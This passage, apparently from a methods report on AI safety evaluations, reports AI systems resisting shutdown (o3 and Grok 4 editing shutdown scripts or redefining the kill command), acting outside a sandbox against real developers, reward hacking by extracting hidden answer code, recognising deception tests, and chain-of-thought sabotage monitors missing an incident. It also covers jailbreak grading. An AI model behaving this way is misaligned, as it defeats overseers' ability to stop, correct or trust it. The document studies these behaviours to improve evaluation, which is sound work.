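In two experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model gave different answers from those it gave during the incident. In the first, researchers showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model's chain of thought had clearly treated incoming evidence as real about 1 percent of the time, called it simulated 72 percent of the time, and ignored the question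 27 percent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the copies had to answer and the original model did not, but even when the original model took a position, it almost never classified the evidence as real.

In the second, more informative experiment, researchers reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload and added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. If belief in a simulation had been driving the behaviour, weakening that belief should have made a difference. The behaviour did change when an added line stated flatly that the host was on the public internet. The model then never continued with the upload by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a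 simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage in the chain of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as causing no real harm. Even so, Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, since researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience should reduce misreadings, but researchers can't find a cause in the text if the model never wrote it down.

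AISI ran into the same limit when agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the institute could say that the behaviour was possible and sustained, but could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

### GPT-5.5 and the test it recognised

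The chain of thought can still change an evaluator's conclusion when it is used alongside another record. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Apollo tested a version of it for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo set up situations in which the information available to the model indicated that a high score might lead its developers to remove a capability or block its release. It then compared the results with those from a counterfactual condition, which used the same task without that incentive.

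GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two question-and-answer tests, with and without an incentive to do badly, and scored 99.6 percent on a third task that rewarded a score below 50 percent. It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's tests that did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on any of these tasks. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have recorded a pass with no concerns.

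Apollo also read the model's reasoning. On the third task, 52 percent of samples in the sandbagging condition showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested, compared with 0 percent in the counterfactuals. In some samples, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval".

The 0 percent suggests that the incentive, not the questions, gave the test away. GPT-5.5 may have scored highly because it has no tendency to sandbag, or because it recognised a test of honesty and chose not to. Both explanations predict the same score, so the answers don't show which is right. The reasoning doesn't settle it either, but it shows that the second explanation is plausible. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in a test it often recognised.

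The other 48 percent of samples are some evidence for the more comforting explanation. If the score and the awareness ratings cover the same samples, the model was right more than 99 percent of the time when it showed no clear sign of suspicion, even if every wrong answer came from this group. But Apollo could rate only the awareness that the model put into words, which weakens this argument.

Across all of Apollo's tests, the share of samples with visible awareness of being tested rose from 11.7 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex to 17.3 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 22.1 percent for GPT-5.5. It then fell for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. Forkast, a news site, quotes Apollo's warning that the model might be less aware of tests or that its awareness might be "less visible to evaluators". Forkast concludes that the model has learned to hide its awareness,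 a stronger claim than Apollo made.

Apollo could make these comparisons only because it could read the reasoning. OpenAI says it gives reasoning traces to evaluators who need them to assess deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness, and that METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

Many of the 6,390 transcripts in AISI's study ran to more than 10,000 words, so nobody was going to read them all. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found it infeasible to read every transcript when it searched for cheating in its own tests. Staff from both institutes contributed to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, which sets out seven steps:

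1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the transcripts in a database.
3. Read some of them by hand.
4. Turn the general question into specific signals.
5. Build a scanner, an automated search for those signals that uses either text matching or a language model with written criteria.
6. Validate the scanner against correct labels, usually from human readers.
7. Use the results, either to fix the test or as data for statistical analysis.

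AISI built Inspect Scout, a free tool for analysing transcripts, with the software group Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, evaluation awareness and attempts to use unavailable tools. In its documentation, Meridian Labs recommends a separate database for each project so that the set of transcripts does not change during the analysis. In October 2026, AISI introduced Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

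AISI's study shows why the third step is needed before running the scanner. By reading a sample of failed attempts, the researchers noticed that one model kept refusing. They then found that about 30 percent of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and that 95 percent of the model's messages in these were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered its refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In the pass rate, these refusals counted as failures to solve the exercises, although the model hadn't tried to solve them.

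Tool outputs deserve as much attention as the model's own words. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a set of tests of harmful behaviour. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the models that they were being tested.

Simple searches miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models refused in too many different ways for this to work. A language-model scanner handles varied wording better but makes its own errors, so the guide recommends checking a sample of the transcripts it did not flag as well as those it did. The right sample size is still an open question, as is the best way to detect evaluation awareness. The guide also recommends measuring the same behaviour in more than one way. For a shutdown test, an evaluator could search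 the tool calls for edits to the script, scan the reasoning for plans to avoid shutdown, and read the runs where the two methods give different results.

### Publishing the records

Most readers see only excerpts from transcripts, and the choice of excerpt can determine what they conclude. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it reasoned that an upload to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. A reader who saw only the first passage would probably conclude that the model knew the internet was real, while one who saw only the second might think it had made an honest mistake. Anthropic quoted both passages and published the full transcript, so readers can judge for themselves.

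That transcript covers one of the seven runs in the four incidents. To check Anthropic's comparison with the other models, readers still have to rely on its account of the other six. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to use individual examples to illustrate, and to base conclusions on the whole set of transcripts. The same rule should apply to publication. If an operator releases seven transcripts of sabotage from 100 runs, readers can check that the sabotage happened, but they need the other 93 to check the rate or to see what the model did differently when it complied.

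Numbering runs makes omissions easier to spot. The operator should assign each run a number before it starts, then publish a list of all runs with the date, model version, settings and outcome, including runs that crashed or that the operator discarded. Any gap in the numbers then needs an explanation. If evaluators disqualify results, for example because of reward hacking, OpenAI asks them in its guidance to report how those cases affected the score.

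Redacted transcripts and logs can still serve as evidence if the operator marks each cut and states what kind of material it removed and why. A reader loses almost nothing when a password is replaced with "Account password removed", but an unmarked cut could hide either a password or an instruction to the model to resist shutdown.

Operators should also keep records even if they don't publish them. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that, after the incident in its cyber tests, AISI scanned about 40,000 stored transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. It could not have done this if it had saved only the final scores.

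Publishing full transcripts can make future tests less reliable. If the transcripts end up in training data, later models may know the tasks or recognise the set-up. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks partly for this reason. An operator who wants to reuse a test can give the complete transcripts to a named outsider and publish only the list of runs, with a hash for each file. After retiring the test, the operator can release the transcripts so that anyone can check them against the hashes.

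## Deciding whether a claimed success is real

Even with a complete and accurate transcript, someone has to decide whether the run succeeded. There are three common ways to do this. An end-state check is a program that inspects the test environment after the run, for example to see whether a file has changed. A flag is a secret string that the operator hides where only a successful attack should reach it, so a model that produces the string has presumably carried out the attack. The third way is for a person or a language model to read the record and judge whether the run succeeded.

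Each method can count a success that didn't happen (a false positive) or miss one that did (a false negative). A random flag is almost impossible to guess, so false positives are rare unless someone has left a copy where the model can read it. But a model that takes over a machine without opening the file with the flag scores zero, which is a false negative.

### Scoring a shutdown run

In a shutdown test like Palisade's, the operator can check whether the shutdown script changed and whether the process is still running, and can ask the model what it did. The operator could also add a flag by attaching a random code to every maths problem after the shutdown point. A model that submits one of these codes must have kept working.

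| Evidence | How it can wrongly suggest resistance | How it can miss resistance |
|---|---|---|
| The script changed | The harness altered the file, or the model fixed a typing error | The model blocked the shutdown in some other way, or restored the file afterwards |
| The process is still alive | The shutdown command crashed, or the check ran too early | The model resisted, finished its problems and exited before the check |
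| The model submitted a later code | The harness revealed the codes too early | The model blocked the shutdown but solved no more problems |
| The model's own account | The model admits to sabotage that it didn't commit | The model says it complied when it didn't |

The signals are more useful in combination. If the script is intact, the process stopped on time and no later code appears, the model probably didn't resist, regardless of the text it produced. If the script was edited but the process still stopped, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have tried to resist and failed. A failed attempt should count in a test of what the model tends to do, but not in a test of whether the operator can stop the machine. The operator needs to decide whether it counts before seeing the results, which could tempt them to choose the more interesting answer.

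### When an answer is not a successful attack

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to provide help it would normally refuse. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies often counted a jailbreak as successful if the response did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. This check is easy to run but crude, because a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful, or open with an apology and then provide everything the attacker wanted.

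StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, gives refusals a score of zero. It rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are, and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, credits StrongREJECT with showing that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning that the model hadn't refused but had provided little real content.

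A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose under a jailbreak, using tasks with known answers such as maths problems. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 91 percent. A jailbreak's success rate poorly predicted the size of the loss, and the loss was no smaller in more capable models.

That last finding now looks out of date. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7 percent. In a preliminary test of a many-step task, however, Opus 4.6 lost about 40 percent. An evaluator therefore shouldn't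 assume that a jailbroken answer is useless, but should still check whether it is correct, especially in long tasks.

### How often automated graders are wrong

Evaluators now usually score responses with a program, because a single study can produce many thousands of them. Gao tested four such programs on 596 responses that three people had labelled. One was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses. The other three were small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to grade responses.

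| Grader | Share of its flags that people agreed with | Share of harmful responses it flagged | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The last column is derived from Gao's other figures. By the human labels, the rate was about 45 percent, but the same responses could produce a reported rate of 3 percent or 53 percent, depending only on the grader. Gao did not tune the prompts, however, and the models are small, so the worst figures probably don't show much about how a strong grader with carefully written criteria would perform.

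Mu compared six published grading methods on two sets of human-labelled responses, using one larger model for the five methods that need a language model. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the second. StrongREJECT came second with 89.5 and 93.0 percent. The JADES team also built the first set, which may have favoured their method, but JADES ranked first on the second set too.

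High agreement with people can be misleading when successes are rare. The JailbreakBench method, in which the model gives one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5 percent of the second set. But only 73 of the 330 responses in that set were successful jailbreaks, so a grader that rejected every response would have scored 78 percent. About 35 percent of the responses that JailbreakBench flagged as successful jailbreaks were not.

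*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The team collected 6,642 human labels on responses that four openly available models gave to harmful requests, mostly under attack. Four automated graders, including the HarmBench classifier, did only slightly better than chance on average. The same classifier had agreed with people on about 90 percent of Gao's responses.

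The choice of responses probably explains much of this difference. Schwinn and colleagues paid for labels only on responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to score. For their main comparison, they also balanced harmful and harmless examples. Their result is still worrying because the flagged responses are the ones that make up a reported success rate, but it doesn't mean that graders are near chance on ordinary responses.

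Schwinn and colleagues also found that a grader's mistakes can inflate the measured success of some attacks. Best-of-N, for example, makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts at one request and keeps the response that a grader rates most harmful. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, 10,000 harmless responses will produce about ten false successes. They suggest collecting several flagged responses for each request, so that the result doesn't depend on a single grading error.

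### Checking the people who check the grader

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, counted a response as a success only if it gave specific, actionable help with the attacker's original goal. If an attacker asked for one kind of attack software and the model supplied another, that was a failure, even though the response was harmful. For technical requests, the response also had to be detailed enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, although the researchers didn't test whether it was accurate. FAR.AI also gives an unusually detailed account of its grader's errors.

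The automated grader scored each response separately for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content it contained. It flagged a response only if all three scores were high enough. Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses by hand, with a second person labelling a fifth of them. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.80 after correcting for chance. In the final comparison, the grader wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of failed attacks and missed 23.6 percent of successful ones.

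The first human labels were also sometimes unreliable. Reviewers reread the 84 responses on which the grader and the labeller had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and overturned 18 of the human labels. For GPT-5.5, the labellers had found five successes in 100 responses, and the grader had flagged two others. The reviewers decided that none of the seven was real. A report based on either first pass would have given a small, nonzero success rate.

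This review could only improve the grader's apparent accuracy, because nobody reread the responses on which the grader and the labeller had agreed. Any mistake they shared stayed in the data. It would have been useful to reread a random sample of those responses too.

The share of successes the grader missed also depends on how the researchers chose the responses. For the two weaker models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they selected 400 responses so that the grader had flagged roughly half. Among the unflagged half, about 28 percent were real successes. If the grader flags only a fifth of all responses, and the success rates among flagged and unflagged responses stay the same, it misses more than half of the successes instead of the quarter it missed in this sample. The sample contained no real successes against GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so it provides no estimate of how often the grader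 would miss one from those models.

Evaluators can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine people independently labelled 40 responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it legitimised harm and 0.63 on whether it enabled harm. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 responses, so disagreement on those can't be measured.

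### Verifying bounty and competition entries

A bounty programme pays outsiders for attacks that work, and a red-team competition ranks them. In both, the organiser can ask for the exact prompt and rerun it on the same version of the model. This rules out doctored screenshots and tests whether the attack works more than once. An attack that succeeds in one attempt in twenty will usually fail a single rerun, so the rules should state how many reruns there will be and how many must succeed.

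Some competitions avoid judgement by choosing a target that a program can check. Contestants in HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, had to make a model output an exact phrase. A match is easy to verify and leaves little room for dispute, but it shows only that the contestant could control the output, not that the same attack would produce anything dangerous.

A bounty for dangerous information needs a stricter rule. In 2024, Anthropic offered a bounty for attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. It gave participants ten forbidden questions, and a universal jailbreak (one attack that works across many requests) had to get detailed answers to all ten. A lucky success on one question therefore matters much less, although someone still has to judge whether each answer is detailed enough.

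Timm and colleagues use a similar rule for attacks they generate themselves. They first try each attack on eight requests in a subject area, then on 24 more if it works on at least half, and finally on 72 if it passes again. They call it universal if it succeeds on at least 75 percent of the 72. This rule is demanding because their grader misses many successes. If the grader misses 24 percent, an attack that really works on every request will score about 76 percent on average and will sometimes fall below the threshold. The published counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low.

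Contestants also have a reason to exploit the grader, because its verdict determines the prize. Even if they are all honest, when thousands of people keep submitting variations until one scores, the winning entries will include a disproportionate number of the grader's mistakes. Organisers can usually have people read every winning entry, since there are few of them. They should also let contestants appeal rejections, or nobody may notice the grader's false negatives.

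Later reuse by other researchers is further evidence that an entry worked. Some of the 28 jailbreaks in Anthropic's study of lost accuracy came from the company's bounty programme. The researchers turned each jailbreak into a template and applied it to new questions, so the results no longer depended on the original participant's account.

### How METR rescored GPT-5.4

Human review can change a result a great deal. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has an estimated 50 percent chance of completing, based on how long a human expert would need. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's time horizon was initially about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR accounted for them.

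METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its usual review, which covers six runs per task, or about a thousand in total. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide the scores. If the flagging step misses a case of reward hacking, that run will probably remain in the results as a success, so the lower figure for GPT-5.4 could still be somewhat too high.

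For each flagged run, the reviewers had to decide whether the model had solved the task or found a way around it. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Some cases are clear, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a later evaluation, extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Shortcuts that the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited are harder to judge, because reviewers might disagree about whether they are cheating or clever solutions.

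They also had to decide what score a disqualified run should get. METR (2026) showed how much this matters for GPT-5.6 Sol by calculating the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.
- Discarding the runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.

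None of these choices is obviously right. Scoring a cheating run as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as a success rewards the model for finding a bug. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

How evaluators should treat runs in which the model cheated depends on what they are measuring. Those runs distort an estimate of programming ability, but they are the evidence needed to estimate how often the model breaks rules. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness, although it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

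### Correcting a rate for grader error

When people can't read every run, they can estimate the grader's error rates from a labelled sample and use them to correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of other runs that it leaves unflagged.

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator scores 1,000 shutdown runs, and the grader flags 60 of them as sabotage. Its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.97. The flags include both real sabotage and false alarms, so:

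flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9 percent

Of about 39 real cases, the grader caught 31 and missed 8. Its other 29 flags were false alarms. Even if both error rates are exactly right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 6 percent, because the number of flags varies by chance.

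If the specificity were 0.94, the top of the fraction would be 0.06 + 0.94 − 1, which is zero. A grader with that error rate would flag, on average, 60 of 1,000 runs even if the model never sabotaged anything, so the count would provide no evidence of sabotage. Someone who read the 60 flagged runs might still find a real case.

A small labelled sample can't reliably tell these two situations apart. If the grader wrongly flags 3 of 100 innocent runs, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8.5 percent, so the operator would not know whether the corrected sabotage rate was 3.9 percent or zero. In the FAR.AI study, 8 false alarms in 354 failed attacks gave a narrower range of 1.1 to 4.4 percent. Sensitivity matters less here, because lowering it from 0.80 to 0.60 would raise the corrected rate only from 3.9 to 5.3 percent.

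For graders that flag too much, Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct. This gives 3.1 percent in the invented example, because it removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the missed cases. The share of correct flags also varies with how common real successes are, so a share measured on one model may not hold for another. In the FAR.AI sample, 96 percent of flags were correct, but both flags for GPT-5.5 were wrong.

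The full formula has a similar weakness, because it assumes the grader makes errors at the same rate in the test as in the labelled sample. The results of Schwinn and colleagues are a good reason to doubt this when the attack or model changes. Operators should therefore draw the labelled sample from the test itself.

### What to publish about scoring

A report should state the rule for counting a success and show that the operator set it before the runs began, for instance with a dated copy held by an outsider. For a shutdown test, the rule should define how to score failed attempts, harmless edits and crashed processes. If the operator has to change the rule after seeing an unexpected case, the report should give the result under both versions, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

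*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It formally excludes red-team tests, but this advice applies to them just as well. The sample should be random and include runs the automated grader didn't flag, and the human readers shouldn't know the grader's verdicts.

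A random sample may still reveal little about rare failures. In the invented example, 8 of the 940 unflagged runs are real cases, and a sample of 100 has about a 40 percent chance of missing them all. The operator can supplement the sample with runs of a model instructed to resist. These cases may be more obvious than spontaneous sabotage, so sensitivity estimated from them is probably too high.

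The report should count each kind of disagreement between human readers, and between them and the automated grader, as well as giving the overall percentage of agreement. When successes are rare, two graders can agree on 98 percent of runs and still disagree on every run that either of them marked as a success.

Readers need to see the disputed runs, along with each grader's verdict and the reason for the final decision. An operator may have to restrict access to dangerous jailbreak responses, but shutdown transcripts rarely contain anything dangerous.

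## Controlled experiments on shutdown and the dispute over their meaning

A grader can establish that a model rewrote a shutdown script, but not why. Finding out why usually takes a controlled experiment, in which the operator changes one feature of the test, keeps the rest the same and compares the results. Palisade's shutdown test is the best-documented example, partly because researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt it and changed features they chose themselves. The two groups mostly agree about what the models did but disagree about how to interpret it.

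### Palisade's test, step by step

In Palisade's test, the model ran a command in a sandbox to fetch each maths problem. According to Clark's *Import AI 414* (2025), it learned after the third problem that its next request would shut the computer down. A compliant model still requested the next problem. The request triggered a shutdown script, which the model could read and edit beforehand. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 model defied shutdown commands in autonomy test* describes o3 overwriting the shutdown instruction and redefining the kill command.

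Palisade ran the test with and without a line asking the model to "allow yourself to be shut down". These are some of the counts from May 2025:

| Model | Told to allow shutdown? | Sabotaged runs out of 100 | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-mini | Yes | 12 | 7.0–19.8% |
| o3 | Yes | 7 | 3.4–13.7% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 1 | 0.2–5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0 | 0–3.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 0–3.7% |
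| o3 | No | 79 | 70.0–85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 9 | 4.8–16.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 3 | 1.0–8.5% |

o3's drop from 79 to 7 is far too large to be luck. If the line about shutdown was the only difference between the two batches, it caused the drop, so the wording of the prompt has a large effect on whether the event happens. The seven remaining runs are what made the news. Palisade said it knew of no earlier case in which a model had prevented its own shutdown despite explicit instructions, as Live Science reported.

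### What a hundred runs can show

The intervals in the table use a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson. For k sabotaged runs out of n, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For o3 with the instruction, p is 0.07 and n is 100, which gives (0.08921 ± 0.05357) / 1.03842, or 3.4 to 13.7 percent. If Palisade repeated the batch many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

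The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when the count is zero. It gives 0 ± 0, as if a hundred clean runs had proved sabotage impossible. Wilson's upper limit for zero is z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7 percent. (The 3 percent given earlier for zero in 100 is a one-sided bound, which asks only how high the rate could be.)

In the May results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet "complied every time" and o4-mini "resisted once", which is too small a difference to distinguish the two companies' models. A model with a true sabotage rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of zero sabotaged runs in a hundred, and also a 37 percent chance of exactly one. Getting the upper limit on the sabotage rate below 1 percent takes about 380 runs without sabotage.

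The same caution applies to changes within one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0 sabotaged runs to 3 when Palisade removed the instruction. If the instruction had no effect, all three would fall in the batch without it about one time in eight, so the change could easily be chance. Gemini's change from 0 to 9 is much better evidence of an effect, since the same calculation gives about one time in 600.

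A confidence interval covers only random variation across independent runs with fixed settings, so it does not account for the effect of changing the prompt, which changed o3's result by 72 percentage points.

### Thirteen models and the system prompt

Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), largely removes the problem of small numbers. It reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn* reports that 8 of the 13 prevented the shutdown at least once in 1,000 attempts when they were not instructed to allow it, and that 6 still resisted when they were. "At least once" is a low bar, because a model that resisted once counts the same as one that resisted 950 times.

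Ukranews also reports that Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 usually allowed the shutdown unless asked to avoid it. Their low scores are therefore probably not due to the test failing to detect resistance.

The philosopher David Thorstad reports more of Palisade's figures in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered problems after the one that should have ended the run. Without an instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction in the user prompt to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and 2 percent of the time when also told that this took priority over "literally any other instruction".

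Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt instead of the user prompt. An application's developer writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, and the person using the application writes the user prompt. The result was surprising because OpenAI says it trained o3 to follow developers' instructions over users' when the two conflict, so moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt should have made it more effective.

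Palisade could not explain this. The move may change both the authority of the instruction and its position in the text. If the maths task stays in the user prompt, it becomes the last thing the model reads before it starts. An operator could test the effect of position by putting both instructions in the system prompt and varying their order. Whatever the cause, the finding matters in practice because a company that builds a product on a model would normally put its shutdown rule in the system prompt.

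News reports seem to have confused the effects of the instruction's wording and its placement. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* and Landymore's *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”* both say that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under stricter wording. Thorstad, however, reports that the strictest wording almost eliminated resistance. The 97 percent most likely comes from runs with the instruction in the system prompt, which would also explain why Landymore gives 23 percent for o3 and Thorstad gives 2 percent.

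The rise in Grok 4's shutdown resistance is probably real. If each figure comes from 1,000 runs, the confidence intervals are about 91 to 94 percent and 96 to 98 percent. With 100 runs each, the intervals would overlap, and evaluators could not tell whether the instruction had made Grok 4 worse or had no effect.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), Palisade's July report, also contains a figure that is easy to misread. It gives a 47 percent sabotage rate for codex-mini despite an instruction to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The rate in May was 12 percent, but the two figures come from different experiments, so the increase can't simply be attributed to the clearer wording. According to a footnote, Palisade had made several other changes that increased resistance, chiefly the move to the system prompt.

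### Google DeepMind's objection

The first Palisade prompts asked the model both to finish its problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether this conflict was enough to explain the behaviour.

The researchers rebuilt the environment from Palisade's published transcripts. The model was supposed to collect all the problems first and submit its answers at the end, so it would lose the work it had already done if it was shut down halfway through. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times in each condition, and o3 and o4-mini about 500 times each in the last three conditions.

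| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | Not reported |
| Advance instruction to comply | 84% | Not reported |
| Clarified instruction: shutdown comes first, and the model should keep asking for the next task | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% | 100% |
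| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% | 100% |

The 7 percent figure makes Gemini look far more resistant to shutdown than the 9 sabotaged runs in Palisade's batch do, mostly because the two groups scored runs differently. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another task. Saving its results, submitting early or looking at the script counted as failures, even if the shutdown then went ahead.

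In some more serious failures, Gemini tried to rename the shutdown file or remove the file's permission to run, even when instructed to comply.

The researchers could read Gemini's reasoning, which Palisade couldn't do for OpenAI's models. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the instruction, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89 percent of these runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One of the researchers later compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

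Google DeepMind concluded that the results suggest the model misread what had priority, and that they are weak evidence of self-preservation. The team still considered the behaviour a safety concern, but classed it as a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, where neither the user nor the model is pursuing anything harmful.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for this view. If a model resisted shutdown in order to keep running, it would have the same reason to resist after finishing its problems, but none of the three did. With zero in 1,000, the upper limit on Gemini's rate is about 0.4 percent, and with zero in 500, the limit for each of the other two is about 0.8 percent.

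The threat to wipe and replace the model is less informative than it looks because the researchers added it to a prompt that already produced perfect compliance. A mild preference for survival could have been present but outweighed by the very clear instruction. If they had added the threat to the prompt with 84 percent compliance, such a preference could have shown up as a lower rate. The clarified prompt also changed two things at once by stating the priority and telling the model how to comply. The instructions on how to comply were needed because Gemini sometimes stopped calling the command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. That confusion would count against a model under Google DeepMind's scoring but would not produce a rewritten script.

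### Unclear instructions or wrong priorities

Palisade replied that its stricter wording had reduced resistance in many models but had not always eliminated it. Live Science reports that Palisade said ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation". Palisade thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. This may have taught some models to put finishing a task above following instructions carefully.

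This is close to Google DeepMind's account. Both groups think the models were trying to finish the maths problems, but they disagree about whether a clear instruction would have stopped the models.

Grok 4's figures support Palisade here. The wording "allow yourself to be shut down, even if you have not completed the task" makes clear which instruction comes first, yet Grok 4 still resisted in about two-thirds of runs with an instruction to that effect. Either it misunderstood a plain exception, or it understood the exception but gave it too little weight. "Ambiguous instructions" is a poor description of the second possibility. A commenter on Google DeepMind's analysis made a similar point with the example of a maths quiz, in which a pupil who has been told to hand over the pen if asked would not normally hide it.

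However, the fall from 67 to 2 percent shows that Grok 4 could follow the instruction once the wording was emphatic enough, and one extra sentence should not eliminate a strong drive to stay on. Google DeepMind published no results for Grok 4, so the perfect scores it reported for three other models don't contradict Palisade's finding. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, those prompts also worked less well than Google DeepMind's.

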